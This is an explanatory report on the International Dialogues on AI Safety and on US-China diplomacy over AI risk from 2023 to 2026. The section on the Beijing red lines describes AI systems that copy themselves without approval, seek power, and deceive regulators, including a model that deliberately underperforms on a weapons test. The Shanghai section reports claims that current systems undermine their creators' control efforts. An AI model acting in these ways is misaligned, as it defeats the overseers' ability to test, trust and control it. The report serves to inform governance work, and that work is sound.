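# The 2024 Beijing Dialogue on AI Safety and US-China Diplomacy on AI Risk

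## Unofficial diplomacy and China's invitation to Bletchley Park, 2023

On 10 and 11 March 2024, senior AI scientists and governance scholars from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines", a list of things that no AI system should do and that no developer should build one to do. On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials, according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This was roughly what foreign policy specialists mean by unofficial diplomacy. The scientists could not commit any government to anything, but they reached agreement across the sharpest rivalry in the field and took the list to officials, because only governments can enforce it.

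The Beijing meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in England in October 2023. Within weeks of the first meeting, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a declaration on the risks of AI, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed to open government talks on the subject.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats sort talks into tracks by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments. A minister or ambassador speaks for the state, and whatever they sign commits it politically, if not always legally. Track II talks are unofficial talks between people outside government, such as scientists and former officials, on matters that governments decide. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join them in a private capacity. Neither Track 1.5 nor Track II carries official weight, according to the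 United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*.

The unofficial tracks give participants room to test ideas. An official at a Track 1.5 meeting can float a proposal, see how the other side responds, and then improve it or quietly drop it. American and Chinese nuclear specialists did this from 2004 to 2019, when think-tank experts, retired officials and serving officers met in a regular dialogue on nuclear strategy, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. A Track II group, which has no officials present, can go further from government positions, though its ideas must still reach officials before a government can act on them.

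Governments can also disown such meetings. Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa, in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), quotes George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, who more than once had his staff tell a foreign government that Washington "had nothing to do with" some Track II initiative. Shultz worried that well-meaning amateurs would confuse other countries about the US position. But this deniability is also much of the meetings' appeal. Israelis first met members of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Track II settings when Israeli law forbade such contact, and both sides could find out whether there was anything to negotiate without making public concessions.

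Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, reserves the term "track two" for policy dialogues whose participants have some access to official policymaking, which excludes purely academic conferences. Participants with close ties to government can get an idea heard but tend to think like the officials they know, while independent participants think more freely but nobody in government listens to them. Jones calls this the "autonomy dilemma."

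In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such events, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties on average than their American counterparts. Their main example was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading AI developer that is funded by the central and Beijing city governments and later co-hosted the March 2024 meeting. Such ties may limit what Chinese scientists can say at a dialogue, but they also make it more likely that someone in the Chinese government will hear about the discussion afterwards.

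Track II is a better label for the IDAIS series than Track 1.5, since scientists convened it and wrote its statements, and the senior Chinese officials in Beijing attended as an audience on the second day. Under a strict reading of the definitions, though, the Beijing meeting could count as Track 1.5, because its signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and some UK government officials, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*.

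### US-China relations in 2023

Unofficial channels mattered more in 2023 because official ones were weak. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department had barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, without a licence. Nvidia, the main designer of such chips, then produced versions for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, which kept them just inside the limits. On 17 October 2023 the department rewrote the rules to cover those versions too. American officials described the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese government thought the controls covered far too much.

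Military contact had also broken down. China cut it off after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, according to press reports quoted in NAM's *Biden, Xi Agree on Military Communications, Curbing Fentanyl*. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping began to repair relations when they met in Bali that November. That progress stalled after a Chinese spy balloon drifted over the United States in early 2023, according to Semafor's *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*. The two presidents did not speak again for a year.

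### The first IDAIS meeting, October 2023

In this climate, four scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The others were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does research on AI safety, organised the event with Russell's research centre and the foundation that runs the house. The meeting was openly political, and one of its aims, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), was to "inform intergovernmental processes". The organisers released the joint statement just before governments gathered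 at Bletchley Park.

The full text, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), called on those governments to require developers to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. It also called on them to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require the developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent security and safety audits. Governments would define red lines and immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross these lines.

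The signatories also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

These requests are concrete enough that anyone could later check whether a government had met them. The signatories also called for red lines but did not say what they should be, which left a large gap. They took up that task in Beijing five months later. Only four of the nineteen signatories listed posts at Chinese institutions.

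Guest and colleagues, one of whom was a signatory and the press contact for IDAIS, saw a reason to publish statements from such meetings even if their value lies in frank private talk. They argued that each country may hold back on safety because it assumes that the other will not reciprocate. A public statement weakens that excuse by showing each government that experts on the other side also worry about AI risk. The argument is sensible, but it depends on officials believing that the scientists' fears will influence the other government.

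### How China came to Bletchley Park

The UK's AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 was a Track I event, the first summit of governments on the dangers of advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted China to attend despite tense relations. The Independent's report on the invitation listed several security rows, including the recent arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. Sunak's representative for the summit, Matt Clifford, argued for a global conversation that included countries "with whom we have profound differences", PoliticsHome reported. Sunak made the same case on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. That morning, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed in an interview that China had accepted, as reported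 in LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

Much of the resistance came from Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, asked the government in a letter to withdraw the invitation, and posted the letter on X. The Independent quoted her as saying she was "deeply disturbed". She argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She pointed out that Dowden had earlier decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network, and asked why the same concerns had not guided the guest list. She also wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that Truss preferred to work with allies.

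Truss and Sunak were partly arguing about different things. If the summit was going to produce binding rules or share sensitive technology, doubts about Chinese compliance were a strong reason to exclude China. But Sunak said he was aiming only for a first international statement on what the risks were. Such a statement would give a country no rules to break, though a country could sign it for the prestige and change nothing at home.

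China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Wu spoke at the opening session on 1 November, and the delegation called for developing countries to have a larger say in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) describes Wu on the same stage as Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened the chip rules two weeks before. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy, where three of the four Chinese signatories from Ditchley Park worked, are not on the list.

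China's role on the second day is unclear. Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called "like-minded" governments, including the United States, represented by its vice president. Wu was not on the British list of participants or in the group photograph, and Dowden had told Bloomberg TV that for some sessions "it might not be appropriate for China to join". But the Chinese science ministry told reporters the next day that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). British officials would not comment. The two accounts could both be true, since the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions digital ministers who committed to a joint scientific report, as well as the leaders who met company heads. Wu may have sat with the ministers.

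The main outcome of Sunak's meeting was an agreement that governments would help test new AI models before and after release. China was not a party to it, and its science ministry declined to say why. Ten governments, the European Union and ten Western companies took part. The agreement's text, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), refers to cooperation between governments "with aligned interests".

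### What the Bletchley Declaration committed China to

China did join the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Its language on the danger was strong for a text that 28 countries and the European Union had to accept. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) acknowledges the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or because a system escapes the control its makers intended. The scientists at Ditchley Park had voiced the same fear, and now the American and Chinese governments had both endorsed a statement of it.

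The governments promised very little action. They resolved to identify risks together and build a shared scientific understanding of them, while each developed its own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". They encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total. The declaration did not require anyone to register a model, audit a company or shut anything down, and the only date in the text was 2024, when the governments hoped to meet again. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) classes the declaration as a political commitment, meaning it is not legally binding.

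Two suggestions recorded in the chair's summary were close to the Ditchley demands. One was that governments might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone proved it safe, and the other was that companies' voluntary promises would eventually need a legal footing. The participants left both to later summits. The suggestions are unattributed, and similar proposals were circulating widely in 2023, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the scientists' statement had any effect. Bengio is a stronger link. He had co-convened the Ditchley meeting, and the UK chose him to lead the scientific report on AI risk that the countries present had welcomed.

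Sunak claimed vindication. Some had said not to invite China and others that China would never agree to anything, he said, but "both were wrong". A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) also judged the invitation correct, if politically difficult. That seems right on the narrow question of the invitation, since Britain obtained a Chinese signature on a text about catastrophic risk with no visible drawback and kept the testing work among its partners. But Truss's prediction about compliance was never tested, because the declaration required almost nothing of China.

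### The agreement at Woodside

Two weeks after the summit, on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California. They agreed to restore high-level military contacts and to work together against the fentanyl trade. Biden told reporters that the loss of military contact had been worrying, because "that's how accidents happen". He also announced that the two countries would bring their experts together to discuss the risks and safety of AI (Biden, 2023, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*).

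The two governments' summaries of the meeting, known as readouts, describe the agreement on AI differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and to improve its safety through government talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also records an agreement on "China-U.S. government talks on AI", but doesn't mention risk or safety in connection with them. It lists AI as one of several fields for cooperation, alongside science and technology, and a few paragraphs earlier reports Xi's complaint that American export controls "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Washington wanted to talk about dangerous systems, while Beijing had reason to want the talks to include chips. The White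 House readout made plain that Biden would continue to restrict chip exports.

The AI agreement was a "modest deliverable", as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it. The leaders gave no date, agenda or indication of which officials would attend. The two governments met in Geneva six months later, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). The scientists met again sooner, in Beijing in March 2024.

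## The Beijing dialogue of March 2024 and the meetings that followed

### Two days in Beijing

At Ditchley the scientists had told governments to define red lines, but in Beijing the scientists wrote the lines themselves. The Safe AI Forum hosted the Beijing meeting, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as its Chinese partner. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk had founded the forum after helping to organise the Ditchley meeting. It was still a project of FAR.AI in March 2024 and became independent later that year, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

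The group met at the Aman Summer Palace hotel. They spent 10 March discussing safety research and possible regulation, with a focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, they had agreed on a statement by the end of the day. They probably worked from a draft, since two dozen people had only one day to negotiate the text.

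Company heads joined the senior officials for the presentation on 11 March. The organisers named only one guest, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. They reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but did not say how many officials came or give their ranks or ministries. Those details would help show what the officials could do about the statement. An official from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China, could act on model registration, and one from the foreign ministry could raise red lines with Washington, but a city official could do neither.

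The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* took the officials' attendance as tacit endorsement of the meeting. That is plausible, since senior officials in Beijing would be very unlikely to join foreign scientists there without permission. But the only evidence that the officials liked the text comes from the people who had just presented it to them.

### The five red lines

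IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is about a page long. It warns that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposes five red lines as a way for countries to coordinate. The signatories called the list incomplete and promised to add to it at later meetings.

The first line forbids AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, would cross this line if it could rent a server and install a working copy of itself there unprompted. The line also covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so an agent that could train such a successor would cross it too. Because the text requires both approval and assistance, an AI that built a lab's next model from start to finish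 with no person taking part would cross the line even if the lab had told it to do so.

Under the line on power seeking, no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". An email-sorting agent that gave itself access to a company's bank accounts would clearly breach this. Many cases would be harder to judge, because any useful agent needs some access and the statement does not define "unduly".

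The third line concerns weapons of mass destruction. It rules out AI that would "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design them, as well as AI that would breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A chatbot would cross this line by finding and correcting a novice's mistakes in making a nerve agent, but not by repeating a school textbook. The word "actors" seems to include states. Read literally, the line would stop American and Chinese nuclear laboratories from using advanced AI to design warheads, though nothing else in the text suggests that the signatories meant to go that far.

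The fourth line rules out systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and cause serious financial losses or similar harm, such as one that breaks into a hospital's network and locks the patient records without a person choosing the steps. The line does not apply if a person directs the attack and uses AI as a tool.

The last line, on deception, covers only systems that can "consistently" mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross one of the other four lines. For example, a model might detect that it is being tested for weapons knowledge and deliberately answer badly so that the testers pass it. The other lines depend on this one, because without reliable tests regulators cannot tell whether a system has crossed them.

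The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system can do, even if it never does it. This standard is demanding, but it lets a regulator test for a breach before a model is released. The line on power seeking applies to what a system does, so a regulator may learn of a breach only afterwards. The World Economic Forum (2025), citing the Beijing statement, instead distinguishes harmful uses of AI by people from harmful behaviour by the AI itself. Only the weapons line is mainly about people, which fits the signatories' concern with losing control of AI.

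### Measures to enforce them

Under the enforcement plan, governments would immediately require developers to register models and training runs above certain levels of capability or computing power. Registration would let governments track the most advanced systems in their territory and give them some means of stopping dangerous ones from spreading. Each country's regulators would also adopt rules that met a common global standard. An international audit would check those rules, and countries that failed it would lose access to global markets.

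This trade penalty was the biggest addition to the Ditchley text, which had nothing to deter a country from refusing to regulate. It is also the hardest part to imagine in practice, because the United States and China would both have to let outsiders judge their laws, and other countries would have to be willing to impose the penalty on them. The statement called for new international institutions with powers of enforcement but did not say who would run them or give figures for the registration thresholds. It also left out one of the toughest Ditchley demands, which was for governments to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies.

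The signatories wanted researchers to turn the lines into working tests before any system came close to crossing them. They recommended red teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, and automated testing under human oversight. As at Ditchley, the burden of proof would fall on developers, who might meet it with experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs.

The statement repeated the call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety. Later that month, one signatory, Beijing Academy founding chairman Zhang Hongjiang, publicly argued for a smaller share of at least 10 or 15 per cent, according to *AI Safety in China #13*.

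### Who signed, and who was missing

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories. Twelve have posts at Chinese institutions, and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, who is listed without a post, brings the Chinese total to 13. At Ditchley, four of the 19 signatories were Chinese. The larger Chinese share made the statement more useful as diplomacy, because Chinese officials could not easily dismiss it as a Western text.

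Several of the Chinese signatories had good access to people in power. Fu Ying had worked in the foreign ministry. *AI Safety in China #13* described Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, as highly influential in policy circles. In an interview eight days after the meeting, Xue suggested that countries could agree on "bottom lines" for AI, much as they have common rules for civil aviation safety. On 24 March, Xue and Zhang Hongjiang spoke at the China Development Forum, where Chinese officials meet foreign experts and executives. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley Park, also spoke there but announced no new position.

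Andrew Yao's influence came through his course at Tsinghua, which has produced many company founders, as Meaghan Tobin noted in a New York Times newsletter. Zhang Peng, the head of the AI developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also signed the statement, though their signatures did not bind their companies. Neither had previously said much about the dangers of advanced AI.

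None of the ten Western signatories was a serving or former US official. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading American developers, were also absent. The scientists could hand their text to Chinese officials in person, but no signatory could take it into the US government in the same way. The Chinese officials heard a proposal that would bind both countries from a group that could not tell them whether Washington was interested.

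Britain's part is less clear. *AI Safety in China #13* counted UK government officials among the signatories soon after the meeting, but the IDAIS list does not describe anyone as one. The organisers have updated the list since the meeting. It now mentions the Nobel Prize that Geoffrey Hinton won seven months afterwards, and it places Gillian Hadfield at Johns Hopkins, though the organisers described her in March 2024 as a Toronto professor. One of the 24 may therefore have held a British government post at the time and later left it. Yoshua Bengio certainly had a tie to the British government, through its scientific report.

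The organisers' phrase "China and the West" describes the Beijing meeting more accurately than "US-China dialogue" does. Of the eight Western academics who signed, three worked in Canada, two at Oxford and three at American universities. The other two Western signatories ran the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI, and one further signatory, Kwok-Yan Lam, came from Singapore.

By contrast, China Daily describes a truly bilateral dialogue on AI and national security, in which Colin Kahl of Stanford and Brookings led a US delegation. The two sides met 11 times in five years and published a shared glossary of AI terms in August 2024. That group had a narrower subject and a much more modest product, but people in Washington knew whom to ask about the Chinese side's views.

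Fu Ying had left office, so her signature is weak grounds for calling the Beijing meeting Track 1.5. The second day is harder to classify, because the organisers do not say whether the officials came in a private capacity. Their account suggests something more like a briefing, in which the scientists presented a finished text and the officials responded, and it does not record any official asking for a change.

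### The Cold War comparison

The statement's boldest claim is that coordination between countries, by their scientists as well as their governments, "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the worst years of the Cold War. It says humanity must now coordinate again. The press gave this historical claim a lot of attention. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likened the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

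The sentence is more careful about what scientists can do than it looks, because it is worded so that coordination only "helped" and governments share the credit. Scientists who understand a technology can tell their governments which dangers are real and what kind of inspection would detect cheating, and they can find out whether their counterparts agree. Whether Cold War scientists changed state policy is a separate historical question.

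The comparison is weakest on who controls the technology. Scientists who persuaded a government to limit nuclear weapons had persuaded the weapons' owner, but companies build most advanced AI, so a government that accepted the red lines would still have to impose them on competing firms. AI models are also harder to control than warheads because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. However, some of the Beijing signatories ran AI companies and laboratories, and they could have applied some of the red lines to their own work without a treaty. The statement did not commit them to do so.

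### Venice, September 2024

The third meeting, in Venice in early September 2024, was about enforcement. The Safe AI Forum held it with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed requiring developers to show authorities in their own country that their systems would not cross "red lines such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement".

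The main addition was a set of arrangements for emergencies. The Beijing statement had dealt at length with preventing a breach but included almost nothing on what governments should do after one. Each country would now set up an AI safety authority to register the systems within its borders. These authorities would agree on red lines and on warning signs, such as a system's ability to copy itself, and an international body would coordinate their work. The authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Tobin explained that countries needed a way to discuss risks without making companies reveal trade secrets to competitors.

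The audience was also different. The scientists presented the Venice statement to a group of policymakers and to Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The organisers did not say which governments the policymakers came from. The signatories included a serving official, Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and an employee of a leading American developer, Sam Bowman of Anthropic. They still included no serving US official.

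### Shanghai, July 2025

The series returned to China for a four-day meeting in Shanghai that began on 22 July 2025, with two local research institutes as partners. The scientists concentrated on deception and on AI that escapes human control. In Beijing they had treated these as dangers to prepare for, but the Shanghai statement said that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples.

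In *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Gu (2025) contrasted the two texts. Gu likened the Beijing red lines to the spell that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head in the novel *Journey to the West*, a restraint imposed from outside. The Shanghai statement was about keeping the systems themselves aligned with human values and under human control. It asked developers for "safe-by-design" systems, which are safe from the start without later additions. It also asked for global, "verifiable" red lines, with an international body to coordinate the checking. Verification, already a theme in Venice, makes the lines more credible between rivals, since neither government would restrain its own companies for long based only on the other's word.

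The scientists again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, and the organisers again did not name the officials. The signatories included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Because people this close to the ministry helped agree the text, the label Track 1.5 fits the Shanghai meeting better than the Beijing one.

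### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with an Oxford research centre as co-host. It covered the use of AI by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) gives the full statement, which predicts that people or groups with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

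The London statement says that leading AI powers, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility to coordinate, whereas the Beijing statement did not name any country. The choice of threat probably made this easier, because the two governments can both fear a terrorist with a capable AI model without accusing each other, but they can't do the same with an arms race between their own laboratories.

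The recommendations are more practical than those made in Beijing. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. They would write these levels into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. Developers would give defenders early access to models and check the identity of people who use the most dangerous ones. Governments would make companies screen orders for synthetic genetic material.

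The London text does not mention red lines, but it describes systems that seem to be at or near two of those set in Beijing. The Beijing statement ruled out AI that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. Two years later, many of the same scientists wrote that some systems could execute operations that once took specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. The Beijing statement also ruled out AI that "substantially" helps people design weapons of mass destruction, and the London text reported that AI gave "substantial virology uplift" in planning laboratory work, compared with using the internet alone. Neither finding proves that a red line was crossed, because the first does not show how far the systems act alone, and virology is not weapons design. But the scientists had said in Beijing that nobody should build such systems, and they were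 now asking governments to control access to them.

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) does not mention a session with officials in London. The organisers have kept working on verification between meetings. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how each country could check that the other was keeping its AI safety commitments. Chinese scholars and two of the Shanghai signatories helped write it.

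## Government talks on AI, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, two months after the scientists met in Beijing. The meeting fulfilled the promise Biden and Xi had made at Woodside. Both sides had "set the bar low" for it, according to *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

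The delegations issued no joint text, so the only official accounts are the two sides' separate readouts. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) gives the American version for the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign policy. China's foreign ministry posted its version on a WeChat blog, and Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it.

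| | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the US side | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology officials | The same two people |
| Leading the Chinese side | No name given | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other concerns of each side |
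| Global rules | Build consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems | Give the United Nations the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US restrictions on China in AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents had agreed |

China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party office that coordinates foreign policy. Several of these bodies regulate or fund AI in China, so they could have acted on a safety proposal at home. The American delegates came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which writes the chip export rules. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

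Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* called the American envoys high-level, while RSIS described the officials on both sides as mid-level. RSIS's description seems more accurate, since the people leading the talks ranked below deputy minister. They could explain their governments' policies to each other but had little power to change them.

Watson gave no example of Chinese misuse. Geopolitechs translated the Chinese protest as referring to US "restrictions and pressure". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government republished on its website, used the blunter phrase "restrictions and repression". RSIS took the protest to refer to the export controls, which Washington was then considering extending from chips to AI software. RSIS doubted that the two countries could keep talks on AI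 separate from the rest of their relationship.

The Chinese side called the Geneva talks the "first meeting" of a dialogue, implying that more would follow, but no second round appears to have taken place before Biden left office in January 2025. The next result came from the presidents.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In early May 2024, a State Department official urged China to make the same commitment, according to RSIS.

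RSIS thought China's answer was urgent because its arsenal was growing fast. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* estimated that China had about 500 warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021, though the United States had 3,708.

It is unclear whether the Americans pressed this request in Geneva. Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons, and the delegations seem not to have included the military officials who would normally handle the subject. A week later RSIS was still recommending it for future talks. The delegates announced no progress on it.

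Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US election. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* that the two countries had never made such a declaration before. China had not made one on its own either, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024).

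Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the statement to reporters that day (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). He said the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and that human control was a simple principle to start from. He did not claim that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

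A reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its mind, since China had recently refused to sign a document from a meeting in Seoul, which the reporter described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese government, but noted that there had been no such agreement at Woodside a year earlier. China may have preferred to make the commitment directly to Washington, or may have objected to something else in the Seoul document. Beijing had not accepted the American request in May, but by November it was in a statement by both presidents.

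### What the Lima statement leaves out

The Lima statement applies only to a leader's decision whether to launch nuclear weapons and leaves both countries free to automate the other steps in the process. Before that decision, satellites and radars scan for incoming missiles, computers help to assess whether the signals are real, and military staff prepare targets and options.

An AI system could mistake a harmless rocket launch for an attack and recommend a nuclear response when the president has only ten minutes to decide. A president who followed the recommendation would comply with the Lima statement, because a human would have made the decision. The risk is that people will trust a machine's warning when they have no time to check it. The 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France addresses this risk better because it also requires humans to stay in control of the steps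 "informing" a decision, which include early warning and advice.

The presidents also did not set up a way to check compliance. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether a launch system requires a person's approval. An inspector would need access to some of each country's most secret software and procedures, and neither country is likely to allow that.

Sullivan distinguished the Lima agreement from arms control, which limits how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. He placed it under "nuclear risk reduction", the wider effort to prevent mistakes and miscalculation. That is a fair description. The statement required neither country to give up anything it was known to be doing, so its value lay mostly in what the two governments might add later, which Sullivan hoped for but did not predict.

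When asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that the next administration would honour the statement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." The dispute over chips also continued. In his opening remarks in Lima, Xi attacked the "small yard, high fences" approach, and Sullivan said that Biden's team would urge its successors to keep the controls.

### The return of AI talks in 2026

RSIS warned in May 2024 that a second Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. The Geneva series does seem to have lapsed, since in 2026 the two governments announced a new dialogue instead of resuming the old one. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, mistakenly called the September 2026 talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, which suggests that little of the Geneva channel had survived.

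AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president in nine years. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Stan added that by September the AI chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching the country.

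Academics disagreed about how much the visit had achieved. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited it with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Specialists writing for DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford University, were less sure what would come of the new consultation channels the leaders had announced (*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

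The next talks on AI took place in New York on 20 September, alongside trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade and mentions the AI talks in one sentence at the end.

This was a large change from Geneva, where technology officials and a diplomat had led the talks. Bessent and He were far more senior, and within a week their presidents had approved an agreement. But both men worked mainly on trade. Officials who negotiate over AI and tariffs at the same time may be tempted to make concessions on one to gain on the other, and if the trade talks collapsed, the AI talks could collapse too.

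### The SI Dialogue and the incident channel

Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. On 24 September Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China held the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi's remarks at the White House that day do not fit this description, since he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, as reported in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

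Late the next night the White House published a fact sheet announcing two agreements on AI, and the Chinese government confirmed them on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. The two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

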